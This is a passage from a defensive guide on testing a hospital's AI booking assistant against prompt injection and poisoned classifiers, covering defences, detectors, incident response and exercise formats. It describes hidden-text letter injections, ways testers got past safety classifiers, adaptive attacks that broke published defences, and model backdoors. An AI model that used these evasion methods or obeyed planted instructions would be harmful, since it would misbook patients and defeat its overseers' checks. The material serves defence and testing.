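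The hospital's three testers could combine the methods. They would talk to the clerks and the nurse, then write the first letters by hand. A script would vary the letters that get as far as the model's output, and a language model would rewrite those that narrowly fail. For each weakness, the testers would record which method exposed it first and whether the others did too. After two or three exercises, the hospital would know which method should get more of its ten days.

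## How blue teams build defences, and how those defences are tested

In the invented test of 20 hostile letters, the language model resisted half of those that reached it, and the booking tool carried out every request the model made. A blue team can add defences at the model, at the booking tool and at several other points. Some defences are meant to make the model refuse or ignore attacks, while others limit the damage when an attack on the model succeeds.

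### Checking where data and models come from

The first defence applies before the system reads anything. The contractor can compute a fingerprint of each finished model file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and sign it with a key kept away from the training server. The hospital then refuses any file whose signature doesn't match. This takes little effort and would stop the extortionist from swapping in his own classifier. But if he alters the training records first, the contractor will unknowingly sign a poisoned model. To catch that, the contractor needs a dated copy of the records that nobody can change with the stolen password, and someone to investigate every label that differs from the copy.

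Information about a document's origin can be false. The OWASP AI Exchange advises testers to forge a document's source, author or date and see whether the system trusts the document more. The broker sends his letters through a real practice, so they will pass every check on their origin without any forgery.

### Training a model to resist attacks

Developers can add attacks to the training data together with the correct responses. For the urgency classifier, these would be altered records labelled with the right class. For a language model, they would be documents containing planted instructions, paired with responses that ignore those instructions.

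Training on example attacks stops attacks that resemble those examples. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) points out that image classifiers trained on a fixed set of attacks quickly failed against new ones. Training helped only when it searched for the most damaging change as it went along, and only against the kinds of change it searched for. This search takes more computing time. The hospital could ask its contractor to do this with synonyms and reordered symptoms, but it can't retrain the hosted language model. Language models trained this way also tend to obey text that imitates the system's own messages.

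### Classifiers that screen inputs and outputs

Another model can read what goes into the main model and what comes out, and block anything suspicious. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes such a defence, which Anthropic built against jailbreaks. It has two classifiers, one that checks prompts and one that checks the answer as the model writes it. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written statement of what is harmful and what is allowed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that this first version needed 23 per cent more computing and refused 0.38 per cent of real traffic.

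Anthropic's testers found two ways past the earlier version. They could split a forbidden request into pieces and scatter them through a harmless text, or have the model answer in code words that looked innocent when read without the question. The 2026 version therefore judges each answer together with its question. To save computation, it first uses a probe, a weighted sum of numbers the main model has already calculated. The probe sends about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a larger classifier. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05 per cent of queries.

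Testers then spent an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would work on all eight of their questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They found one serious weakness, but no method that drew out all eight answers in even half the detail an unguarded model would give. This is a strong result, but it can't show that this version is safer than an earlier one that used more compute, in which testers found two serious weaknesses in 226,000 attempts. At the earlier version's failure rate, about half of such tests would find one weakness or none. Cunningham and colleagues also report that experts outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks in an intermediate version, with substantial effort and automated tools.

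These classifiers wouldn't help the hospital, because a letter asking for an early appointment contains nothing about weapons. Other products look for injected instructions, which is harder because genuine referral letters are full of instructions, such as "please see this patient within two weeks". *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on five models. Two of the classifiers, PIGuard and ProtectAI, reduced the share of harmless tasks that agents completed by a quarter to a half on every model.

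### Separating instructions from outside text

The easiest kind of separation to add changes only the wording of the input. Spotlighting adds markers that indicate which text to trust. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text. With either method, the model still processes everything as one text and may follow instructions from the wrong part.

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2025, separates the two by design. Willison (2025), who had proposed part of the design in 2023, explains how it works in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. Suppose a clerk asks the assistant to book an appointment for the patient named in a new letter, on a day that suits her.

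1. A privileged model reads the clerk's request but never sees the letter. It writes a short program: fetch the letter, extract the preferred weekday, look up the dates allowed for the patient's urgency class, and book one.
2. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the letter and returns only the weekday.
3. An interpreter runs the program and tags every value with its source and with who may read it.
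4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a rule, for instance that the range of allowed dates must come from the hospital's triage table. If the rule fails, it blocks the call or asks the clerk.

The sentence in white type can change the weekday, but it can't add a step to the program. Willison's original design had only the first two steps, so an attacker could replace an email address in a document and cause a correct program to send a file to the wrong person. The tags are meant to prevent this.

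CaMeL's creators wrote that it "effectively solves" AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks with planted instructions, but that prompt injection is not fully solved. Later tests confirm the protection but also show a large loss of usefulness. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that an adapted version of CaMeL let through none of 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. In *CaMeLoT* (2026), Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 49 of the 97. Security rules accounted for at least 17 of the failures, but in another 22 cases the plan didn't do what the user wanted, which a better model might fix. Ma and colleagues found CaMeL the most effective defence overall, but it also reduced usefulness the most on four of their five models. The exact figures deserve some caution because all three teams have developed competing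 or related systems and they used different settings.

Before this defence can run, someone must document the format of every tool's output, because the privileged model has to write its program before it sees any data. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes this as a modest, one-time job. Someone must also write the security rules and keep them current.

CaMeL's tags can also fail. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes a program that sets a variable to "rich" and changes it only if a secret bank balance is low. When the balance is high, the change never runs, so CaMeL never tags the variable as secret, even though its value reveals that the balance is not low. For the hospital, this threatens patients' records more than the order of appointments. Agents that operate a computer screen have a different problem, because they must judge what they see as they go. *CaMeLs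 Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that even a version with extra checks struggled to tell fake cookie banners from real ones.

### Limiting tools and asking a person

Limits on tools still apply when an attack has manipulated the model. For example, the hospital can remove the assistant's permission to delete appointments, because the assistant doesn't need it. However, a list of permitted tools is often too coarse. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that if a system may send email, an injected instruction can still leak data in a plausible message. The limits therefore have to cover each request a tool handles, such as which addresses it can send email to. Tight limits block some legitimate work, and they go out of date when the hospital adds a clinic or changes its rules.

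*Bounded Agents* (2026) tests such limits with forged tool calls instead of hostile text. A hospital that tests only with letters containing hostile text may conclude that its limits worked when the model had ignored the letter.

Human approval is the last layer, and it can stop a harmful request that every other layer has passed, as long as the reviewer pays attention. Willison worries that people who must constantly approve actions will start approving everything. With 300 letters a day and eight clerks, each clerk would make nearly 40 decisions if every booking needed approval, but only two if 16 bookings did. The OWASP AI Exchange advises red teams to test whether urgent wording, confusion or repetition gets a request past the reviewer. The approval screen should show the patient's urgency class, the old and new dates and who would lose the slot. It should leave out the assistant's explanation,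 because the letter may have influenced it.

Nikolaou and colleagues check a whole plan before any of it runs, so they can enforce rules such as "no strong action without approval". In a test designed to show the method's advantages, it caught all seven unsafe plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. But the approval rule checks only that the plan has requested approval, so at the hospital the booking tool would also have to wait for the clerk's answer.

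### Twelve defences and attackers who adapt

Developers of many of these defences had tested them on fixed lists of known attacks, and most reported attack success rates near zero. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, tested twelve of the defences with adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs to target the defence and revises after each failure.

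The researchers used four kinds of attacker. Three were programs that repeatedly revised their attacks. The first used the model's gradients to choose better words, the second used a language model that learned from rewards over many sessions, and the third had a language model rewrite the most promising attempts, with up to 800 queries per scenario. The fourth was a public contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

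The table shows the results of the search attack on 80 AgentDojo cases. Every defence was protecting Gemini 2.5 Pro except MetaSecAlign, which is itself a specially trained model. The column on harmless tasks covers the full benchmark.

| Defence | Type | Harmless tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeded | Adaptive search succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74% | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | Wording of the input | 75% | 28% | 99% |
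| Prompt sandwiching | Wording of the input | 73% | 21% | 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | 73% | 5% | 96% |
| Protect AI | Classifier | 39% | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Classifier | 72% | 26% | 94% |
| PIGuard | Classifier | 39% | 0% | 71% |
| Model Armor | Classifier | 59% | 28% | 90% |
| MELON | Hidden second run | 58% | 0% | 89% |

MELON runs the agent again with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the same tool calls appear, it attributes them to the outside text. Attackers got past it with text that had a different effect in the second run.

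The other four defences needed different tests. RPO, which adds an optimised instruction to the prompt, failed against 98 per cent of jailbreaks. Circuit Breakers, a form of training against jailbreaks, failed against all of them. StruQ, which trains models to ignore injected instructions, failed in every case tested. The attackers also bypassed Data Sentinel every time. It asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the outside text, and treats failure as a sign of attack.

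In the contest, people wrote hostile texts and watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls. People and the search program both attempted 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in each of these, while the program succeeded in 69 per cent. This comparison favours the people, since up to several hundred of them tried each scenario and the program had one run. Of the three individuals who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75 per cent and the other two did worse than the program.

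The study tested whether the defences could be broken, and its attackers had generous computing power and feedback. For instance, the search program used against the classifiers could see their confidence scores, while the broker would see much less. The study also left out CaMeL and similar designs, because most of the chosen attacks could not work against a plan fixed in advance. That reason is sound, but five of the study's authors had also worked on CaMeL. The study recommends testing such designs on tasks where the plan has to depend on outside data.

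Fixed attacks alone are not an adequate test of a defence. The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so any product added to the model would have scored perfectly. The search program succeeded in 75 per cent of the same undefended cases. The hospital's red team should therefore know which defences are in place, see the result of each attempt and have time for several rounds. It should also attack a copy of the system with the defence switched off, to see what the defence adds. The OWASP AI Exchange adds that attacks must pass through the same filters as real traffic, and that testers should first confirm that each control works under normal conditions.

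### Whether partial defences are worth having

Willison argues that "in application security 99% is a failing grade", because attackers look for the remaining 1 per cent. A broker who sends 69 independently varied letters has an even chance of getting at least one past a filter that stops 99 of every 100.

The usual reply is that a defence can be worth having if it makes attacks take more effort. Nasr and colleagues accept that classifiers block some unsophisticated attacks, and their own figures show a modest increase in the number of queries an attacker needs. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, a successful search took a median of 13 queries with no defence and 46 against PIGuard. The contest results are less consistent. On one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, MELON cut the share of successful submissions from 11.1 to 0.4 per cent, but on one version of GPT-5 the share rose from 1.9 to 2.4 per cent with MELON.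 The participants differed in skill and effort, so these figures don't establish whether the defence made attacks harder.

Evading a defence can also make the attack less useful. Cunningham and colleagues disguised hard science questions in two ways that jailbreakers use and gave them to Claude Opus 4. Its accuracy fell from 74.2 per cent to 32.3 per cent with one disguise and 49 per cent with the other. The difference between the two suggests that attackers may find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

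Newer work on prompt injection supports both sides. The attacker in the study by Ma and colleagues is closer to the broker, since it learns only whether an attack succeeded and has six rounds to revise it. Against PIGuard, it succeeded in 28 per cent of cases with GPT-4o-mini and 4.6 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the fixed attack had never succeeded. PIGuard isn't secure, but it kept this weaker attacker's success rate well below the 71 per cent that the stronger one reached in the 2025 study.

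The average doesn't show how much the results depended on the task. On GPT-4o-mini, attacks against PIGuard succeeded in 17.3 per cent of cases when the user had specified the task fully, and in 54.2 per cent when the user had left the choice of action to the outside text. An assistant that reads a letter and decides what to do about it is in the second situation, where the attacker can write something that looks like ordinary data. Defences that restricted the agent's actions, including Progent, didn't show this difference between tasks.

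So a partial defence is most useful when failed attempts are risky for the attacker. Anyone can try thousands of jailbreaks on an anonymous chatbot account at little risk. But the broker's attempts arrive as letters from a named practice, so 45 failures give the hospital 45 chances to notice him, if the filter keeps the blocked letters and someone looks at them.

### The change that would protect the hospital most

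The hospital should stop letting the language model choose how soon to see a patient. The booking tool would look up the patient's urgency class, work out the earliest date the triage rules allow, and hold any request for an earlier date until a clerk approves it. It would also take the patient's number from the intake record instead of from the model, so that a letter could affect only the patient it concerns. Ordinary code would enforce both rules, so no wording in a letter could change them.

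In the invented test, the tool would then have stopped any of the model's nine requests that specified a date earlier than the rules allow. But patients with a good reason to be seen sooner would have to wait for a clerk's decision. The hospital could build this without adopting CaMeL, since its assistant has only a few tools and does much the same job every day.

As a second step, the hospital could turn each digital letter into an image and read the text from that. This would remove white text but not a hostile sentence in plain view. The broker could still try to deceive a clerk or get his client into a higher urgency class. The classifier reads the same letters, so the red team should target it next.

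## How blue teams detect an attack and respond to it

Some hostile letters will get past any defences, so the blue team also has to notice them and undo their effects. The hospital's plan gives staff one working day to spot an attack. They can only do this if somebody decided months earlier to keep the right records.

### The records a blue team needs

Telemetry is the set of records a running system keeps. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), has one of the most detailed lists of these records. CoSAI's announcement of the framework adds changes to memory, the notes that some assistants keep from one task to the next. The table shows how six kinds of record apply to the hospital.

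| Record | What staff cannot establish without it |
|---|---|
| Inputs, including the standing instructions | Whether the sentence in white type reached the model, and what the model's instructions were that day |
| Outputs | Whether the model obeyed the letter or the booking tool made the mistake |
| Retrieved documents | Which stored letter an instruction came from, if the assistant read it weeks later during another task |
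| Tool calls, with their details and results | Which appointments moved, and so which patients need their old slots back |
| Memory changes | Whether the assistant copied the instruction into its notes, where it would survive the deletion of the letter |
| Model version | Whether an update or an attack changed the system's behaviour, and which patients a poisoned classifier assessed |

Because a model's outputs vary between runs, investigators can't count on reproducing the attack. *When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026) recommends reconstructing it from the logs instead.

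The records also need a shared identifier that follows each letter from the mailbox to the booking. Without one, if the assistant reads a letter at 9.12 and moves an appointment at 14.40, staff would have to guess which of the day's 300 letters caused the change.

Other companies hold some of the evidence. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that developers and deployers may have information that others lack, such as a model's written reasoning. It also lists system documentation and details of the tools among the things investigators need. The hospital's contract with the company that hosts its model should therefore specify what the company will hand over after an incident and require it to announce every change of model version.

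Keeping all this puts patients' privacy at risk. The hospital's logs would contain a second copy of every referral letter, so after 90 working days a thief who broke into the log server could read about 27,000 of them. Meghnagi and colleagues advise organisations to treat such logs as archives of sensitive data, with strict access controls, a limit on how long they are kept, and masking where possible. But masking can destroy evidence, for instance if it removes the patient number from a hostile instruction. Replacing each number with a consistent code would hide the patient's identity while letting staff link the records.

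Deleting logs too soon can also destroy evidence. The extortionist's altered training records have no effect until the next quarterly retraining, and by then a 30-day log would no longer show how those records got in. The hospital could keep full inputs and outputs for 30 days, and tool calls, model versions and changes to the training records for a year. It already stores the letters in patients' files, so the long-term log needs only a reference to each letter and the letter's fingerprint.

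### Rules, classifiers and unusual behaviour

Meghnagi and colleagues recommend combining three methods of detection. The simplest is a rule, which raises an alarm whenever an exact condition holds. For example, the hospital could have a rule that flags letters whose extracted text contains words that aren't visible on the page. Rules need few resources and are easy to explain, but an attacker can get round a list of forbidden phrases by rewording the letter.

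A classifier scores the meaning of a text, so it can recognise an instruction in wording that nobody has listed. But it can also give a real attack a low score, which the next program then treats as strong evidence of safety. The hospital should therefore never let a low score cancel another check, such as a clerk's approval. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), which examines this failure, also warns against testing a detector on the hostile sentence alone, because real attacks arrive inside a document.

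The third method looks for departures from normal behaviour. If a practice usually gets early slots for 5% of its patients and suddenly gets them for 60%, someone should look at its letters, even if each one seems harmless. For jailbreaks, Meghnagi and colleagues suggest watching for a burst of refusals followed by a successful request. This method needs a reliable record of normal behaviour, and a broker who was already active when the hospital compiled that record would look normal. It will probably also miss a broker who sends only two letters a month, and an outbreak of flu could cause a false alarm.

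### Why most alarms are false

Suppose the hospital joins a regional service that screens 10,000 letters a day, two of them hostile, for about 33 hospitals of its size. The service's classifier catches 95 per cent of hostile letters and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of harmless ones. On an average day it raises 1.9 true alarms (2 × 0.95) and about 100 false ones (9,998 × 0.01), so only one alarm in 54 is real.

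In general, the share of alarms that are real is pd / (pd + (1 − p)f), where p is the share of letters that are hostile, d is the share of hostile letters that the classifier catches and f is the false-alarm rate. Because p is so small here, the result depends mostly on f. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.02 per cent, or two false alarms a day, for half the alarms to be real. Raising d to 100 per cent would add only one true alarm every ten days.

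Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, traces this argument in computer security to a 2000 paper by Stefan Axelsson, and thinks the field still lacks a clear idea of what counts as a low false-alarm rate. Prompt-injection detectors have the same problem. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) reports that 89.3 per cent of one detector's alarms were real when a tenth of the texts were attacks. That share would fall to 7 per cent at one attack per thousand texts and, by the same arithmetic, to about 1.5 per cent for the regional service.

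Published false-alarm rates are often far above 0.02 per cent. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports 5.7 per cent for a complete set of defences, mostly because harmless text such as technical documentation reads like instructions. At that rate, the regional service would have about 570 false alarms a day. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) tested the four detectors from its prompt-injection contest on 1,000 real emails from Enron. Three raised false alarms on 4 to 5.7 per cent of the emails, and the fourth raised none.

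Even zero false alarms in 1,000 harmless letters wouldn't show that a detector's false-alarm rate is low enough for the regional service. A detector with a true rate of 0.3 per cent, or 30 false alarms a day for the service, would have about a 5 per cent chance of passing that test. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 0.02 per cent, testers would need about 15,000 harmless letters without a false alarm, which is 50 working days of the hospital's post. Testers also have to set the threshold before the test. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) reports detection at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, but acknowledges that choosing the threshold on the same harmless texts used for the test favours the detectors.

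The service can instead send every flagged letter to a second check, such as a larger model. If this check also catches 95 per cent of attacks and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless letters, and its mistakes are independent of the first classifier's, about one false alarm and 1.8 true alarms remain each day. But the mistakes probably won't be independent, because the instructions in a genuine referral letter could fool both checks. The table includes a second check that clears only 80 per cent of the false alarms.

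| Arrangement | False alarms a day | True alarms a day | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, 1% false-alarm rate | 100 | 1.9 | 2% |
| Classifier, 0.02% false-alarm rate | 2 | 1.9 | 49% |
| Second check with independent mistakes | 1 | 1.8 | 64% |
| Second check that clears 80% of false alarms | 20 | 1.8 | 8% |
| Flagged letter followed by an early-booking request | 5 | 0.95 | 16% |

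*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) studies a low-compute detector followed by a second check, and finds that better training data for the detector reduces the second check's load. In applications the detector had seen in training, adding harmless counterparts of the attacks and harmless look-alikes to the training data cut the median share of look-alikes it flagged from 98 to 11 per cent. The gain was less clear in new applications, where adding look-alikes somewhat lowered the detection rate. The calculation also optimistically assumes that the second check catches every attack it receives.

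In the last row of the table, the alarm sounds only if the classifier flags a letter and the assistant then requests an earlier date than the triage rules allow. In this example, one in 20 flagged harmless letters leads to such a request, and the model acts on half of the hostile letters. The alarm misses the hostile letters that the model did not act on, but those changed no appointments, and staff can review them once a week.

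Some rules about tool calls don't need a classifier. For example, a rule can raise an alarm whenever the assistant tries to delete a clinic, which it has no reason to do. If one ordinary letter in 100,000 led to such an attempt, the regional service would have one false alarm every ten days. A rule like this catches only attacks that take that form, but staff have time to investigate every alarm immediately.

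The hospital alone would get about three false alarms a day from the first arrangement and one true alarm every 17 or 18 working days. The clerk can easily check three alarms a day, but after 50 false ones may hardly read the next. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) lists lost trust, interrupted work and extra expense among the harms of false alarms.

### Triage: what happened, and how far it went

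CoSAI adapted its framework from SP 800-61, NIST's guidance on responding to computer-security incidents. Nelson's *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (2026) dates the first version of that guidance to 2004 and the third revision to 2025. OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025) covers similar topics for security staff without deep knowledge of generative AI.

Triage means confirming that something is wrong, classifying it and deciding how urgent it is. An unexplained early slot may be the broker's work, a clerk's mistake or the result of the model misreading an honest letter. In *AI Incident Management*, a presentation for NIST, Raunak and Cihon (2026) separate attacks on an AI system from harm caused by its misuse or malfunction. Malfunctions may be far more common than attacks. In *AI Incident Response Guidebook*, Brennen (2026) reports that 95 per cent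 of 169 AI incidents covered in the media between 1988 and 2021 involved no attacker. That collection ends before language-model agents came into wide use, and it can't include attacks that nobody noticed. Staff should therefore look for ordinary causes while preserving the evidence as if there had been an attack.

They also need to know what the attacker could have reached. Meghnagi and colleagues recommend identifying which documents the compromised session could retrieve, which tools it could use and which other systems relied on its outputs. In the case of the broker's letter, staff would check the appointments the assistant could have changed as well as the one it did change.

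According to Meghnagi and colleagues, the OWASP guide scores severity from 1 to 4 in five categories: the AI's performance, data, availability, reputation and finance, and the effort needed for repair. The highest score becomes the overall severity, so one critical score makes the overall severity critical even if the other four are low. Harm to patients is not one of the five categories, so the hospital should add it as a sixth.

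Staff may want to use a language model to help read the logs. Meghnagi and colleagues warn that the model may refuse to analyse hostile text because of its safety training, and CoSAI warns that attackers can target such a model too. The broker's sentence could mislead the model investigating it, so the model should run in isolation, without access to tools.

### Containment without stopping triage

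CoSAI recommends copying the evidence first and then limiting the damage in a way that suits the system. For a model with memory, this can mean resetting the memory. If the model searches documents, staff can quarantine the source, and if it's an agent, they can disable its tools. CoSAI's playbook for prompt injection has four steps:

1. Software scans users' messages, retrieved documents and the agent's configuration for known hostile wording.
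2. If it finds any, the next step depends on how the text got in. For a user's message, staff suspend the session and review its history. For a retrieved document, they filter it, rank it lower or remove it. If someone has tampered with the configuration, they take the agent offline.
3. The security team receives an alert with the trace of what happened.
4. Staff record the incident.

This playbook has neither severity criteria nor a recovery step, although CoSAI says in its announcement that each playbook includes triage criteria and recovery procedures and is ready for immediate use. It relies on known wording, which the broker can change. Its response for a retrieved document, the closest match to a referral letter, leaves the agent's tools switched on. It also has no step for finding and reversing what the agent has already done, which is most of what the hospital has to do.

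The hospital can fill these gaps by withdrawing the assistant's permission to change bookings. The assistant can still summarise letters while clerks make the bookings, and the classifier keeps triaging. Meghnagi and colleagues want teams to be able to cut off one of an agent's connections within minutes without reinstalling the whole application. They also advise practising this. Discussing an invented incident in a tabletop exercise can't fully replace that practice. The hospital should send letters from the broker's practice to a clerk rather than reject them, because most of the practice's patients have done nothing wrong.

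Next, staff use the shared identifier to find every letter from the practice, every tool call that followed and every patient who lost a slot. Changing the database back may not be enough, because somebody has to call any displaced patient the hospital has already told about a later date.

### Removing the attack and restoring a model

Deleting the letter from the patient's file may leave a copy in the index that many assistants use to find documents. The index stores each passage as a list of numbers so that a program can find passages with similar meanings. The copy can remain there until somebody removes it or rebuilds the index.

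CoSAI's playbook for poisoned retrieval, called Poison-RAG, starts when software detects a suspicious tag, a label attached to a stored item. Staff remove the item from the index, alert the people responsible for tags, correct the tags by hand, rebuild the index and record the incident. These steps would help if an attacker had tagged a letter "urgent", but they don't include inspecting the letter's text. CoSAI's separate playbook for poisoned memory and retrieval records suits the broker's letter better. Staff isolate the suspicious records, inspect them, purge the contaminated ones, update the index and, if necessary, reset the agent's state.

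Restoring an older version of the model helps only if that version predates the attack. Suppose the extortionist stole the contractor's password in February and the contractor retrained the urgency classifier in April. The January version is clean, so the hospital can restore it the same day, though it may perform worse on newer kinds of referral. An older version of the hosted language model would probably be just as vulnerable to the broker's letter, and the hospital may not be able to choose which version it uses.

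Staff also need to follow up on the patients whom the April classifier assessed, who would number about 4,500 after 15 working days. They can run all these patients' records through the January version and ask the nurse to review everyone whom the April version ranked as less urgent than the January version did, starting with patients who had chest pain. This works even if nobody has found the phrase that triggers the backdoor.

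For a lasting repair, the contractor compares the training records with the protected copy and removes the altered ones. It should then retrain from a clean version of the model, because Hu and colleagues found that backdoors in language models can survive further training on clean data. CoSAI also recommends tracking which users' inputs enter the training data. Without such tracking, the broker's letters would become training examples at the next retraining, long after staff had closed the incident.

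Any of these repairs can change behaviour that seems unrelated, so staff should rerun both the hostile letters and ordinary referrals before restoring the assistant's permissions. CoSAI advises restoring service in phases, with closer monitoring and management's approval at the main steps. The assistant could first propose dates for clerks to approve, then book for one clinic, and later for all of them.

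CoSAI recommends holding the review within one or two weeks of resolving the incident, and looking for faults in the system instead of blaming people. After an exercise, the hospital can compare the blue team's account with the red team's log, which is rarely possible after a real attack, and see exactly which letters the blue team missed and how late the team was.

### Observability and controllability

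The Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) proposes two measures of an organisation's readiness to respond. Observability is how far staff can monitor the basis for a system's decisions, its internal state and its data flow in real time. Controllability is how far they can limit the effects of what the system does on its own. The institute links observability to detection and analysis, and controllability to containment, removal and recovery.

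A system that staff can neither observe nor control is unmanaged. If they can only observe it, they can watch the assistant move appointments but can't stop it. If they can only control it, they may have to shut down the whole service because they can't tell which part is at fault. Ideally, they can do both, so they can find and isolate the faulty part while the rest keeps running.

The hospital's hosted model is in the third group. Staff can disconnect it but can't see why it followed instructions in a letter. Full logs at the booking tool partly make up for this, because staff can identify the letter and block the tool without understanding the model. The classifier could come close to the ideal if the contractor shares its training records and keeps older versions ready.

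The institute illustrates the benefits with invented scenarios. In one, a company's planning agent reads a report containing a hidden instruction and orders a shipment in the middle of the night. If the company lacks the two capabilities, staff notice only after the goods have left, and the model's developer and the provider each deny that their part was at fault. If it has them, software blocks the shipment and leaves other operations running. The scenario explains the idea well, but it isn't evidence that the approach works.

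The institute also envisions an "AI as an Incident Judge" that would infer the cause of an incident and choose the smallest effective containment. This could save time at night, but the judge would have to read material that an attacker may have written. The hospital could let such a program withdraw the assistant's permissions but have a person decide whether to restore them.

*AI-IRS* (Nimura, 2026), the slides that the institute's chief researcher prepared for a NIST workshop, calls the two measures "core, measurable criteria", but neither the slides nor the book gives a numerical scale. Nimura recommends testing readiness by recreating real incidents in the operating environment, since repeating the pre-deployment tests isn't enough. He also notes that the book doesn't specifically describe the readiness of the organisation itself, such as whether anyone on duty is allowed to switch off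 a tool.

During its exercise, the hospital can measure observability by counting how many of the red team's successful letters the staff trace to the right booking using only the logs. It can measure controllability by timing how long the assistant keeps changing bookings after someone decides to stop it, and by recording which other services stop too.

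## Exercise formats in which both teams take part

How quickly staff trace a hostile letter depends partly on what they know in advance, since a clerk who expects an attack at ten o'clock will read the ten o'clock letters closely. The format of an exercise determines who knows about the attack, what each team may change and when the exercise ends. The table describes six formats and gives a length for each. The first three lengths would suit an organisation of the hospital's size, and the other three reflect the cases below.

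| Format | Sequence | Length | Who takes part | Ends when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop discussion | A facilitator reveals an invented incident in stages, and people say what they would do | A few hours | Everyone who would have to respond | The script or the time runs out |
| Purple teaming | Attack, look at the records, repair, attack again | One day to a week | Two or three people from each team, and exercise control | The teams have tried and retested each planned attack |
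| Covert live exercise | Attacks hidden in ordinary work, then a joint review | One to several weeks | Red team, staff at their normal work, exercise control | Time runs out or a stop rule applies |
| Contest with defence and attack phases | Defenders fix their defences, then other teams attack them | Weeks to months | Organisers and dozens to hundreds of teams | The closing date passes |
| Open public competition | Anyone attacks a set of targets, often in waves | Three weeks to a month | Organisers, judges, hundreds to thousands of attackers | The closing date passes |
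| Auditing game | The red team plants flaws in some models, and the blue team tries to identify those models | Tens to hundreds of hours of work | Three or four people a side, and a referee | The blue team gives its verdict |

### Talking through an incident

In a tabletop discussion, participants talk through an incident without attacking anything. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held the federal government's first one with private companies on AI security incidents. The four-hour discussion brought more than 50 AI experts from agencies and companies to a Microsoft building in Virginia. They worked through how their organisations would share information and act together after an incident in a system that uses AI.

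With 50 people and four hours, each person has less than five minutes to speak. A discussion of that size can show that two organisations each expect the other to raise the alarm, but not whether any participant is good at reading logs.

The hospital could hold a smaller tabletop exercise in two hours. The facilitator might say that it is six o'clock on a Friday, a clerk has found three unexplained early slots for patients from one practice, and the manager who can switch off the assistant is on a plane. This costs little, needs no test range and may well reveal that nobody on duty has the authority to act. But participants are only predicting what they would do. If the technician says she would disable the booking tool within five minutes, someone should write that down and time her in a live exercise.

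### Hidden attacks and open ones

The hospital's ten-day plan is largely a covert live exercise. The red team mixes the broker's letters with ordinary ones, and the blue team doesn't know which letters are hostile or when they will arrive. Of the six formats, only this one can show whether staff notice an attack that nobody has pointed out to them.

It produces few results, though. If the broker sends three letters and staff catch two, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true detection rate runs from about 9 to 99 per cent. The result also doesn't show why staff missed the third letter. The cause could be a missing log, a badly set alarm or a tired clerk.

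The exercise cannot be entirely covert either, because clerks working in an isolated copy with invented patients know it is a test. The hospital can truthfully tell them that the trial lasts two weeks and that some days will have no attacks, but they will probably still be more alert than usual. Exercise control must also be able to confirm within minutes whether a suspicious letter belongs to the exercise, so that nobody dismisses a real attack as part of it.

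In purple teaming, the teams give up surprise so that they can make a repair and retest it the same day. They may adjust the alarm to fit only the attack letters they have already seen, so the red team should hold some back for the retest.

The covert exercise should come first, because a purple-team day teaches the defenders the attackers' tricks. A second, shorter covert exercise two months later, with new letters, would show whether the repairs and new habits have lasted.

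### A purple-team day at the hospital

Suppose the covert exercise showed that staff had missed letters with hidden text. Two testers, a technician, a booking clerk and one member of exercise control then spend a day in the second copy of the system. The results in the table are invented.

| Time | Work | Red team's record | Blue team's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.30 | Exercise control checks that the copy is isolated, and the teams synchronise their clocks | Fingerprints of 30 hostile letters, 10 held back | Versions of the model, filters and rules, and a check that all logs are on |
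| 9.00 | Exercise control sends 20 ordinary letters | No attacks | 20 bookings within the triage rules, no alarms |
| 9.45 | The testers send 10 letters with an instruction in very pale grey | 4 early slots, according to the assistant's replies | 5 early slots in the booking tool's log, no alarms |
| 10.30 | The teams look for the reason together | Chose grey in case the rule looked only for white | The rule looks only for pure white text |
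| 11.15 | The technician makes the rule compare the extracted text with the words visible on the page, and the teams retest | 10 held-back letters sent, using other ways of hiding text | 9 alarms, and 2 more when the 20 ordinary letters run again |
| 13.00 | The technician makes the booking tool hold early dates for approval. The testers send 10 letters that openly claim a consultant's support, among 10 honest ones | 6 requests for early slots, 2 successful | 10 requests held, 6 of them hostile. The clerk approves 2 of the 6 |
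| 14.15 | The clerk explains her decisions | The name of a familiar consultant helped | The approval screen didn't show who would lose the slot |
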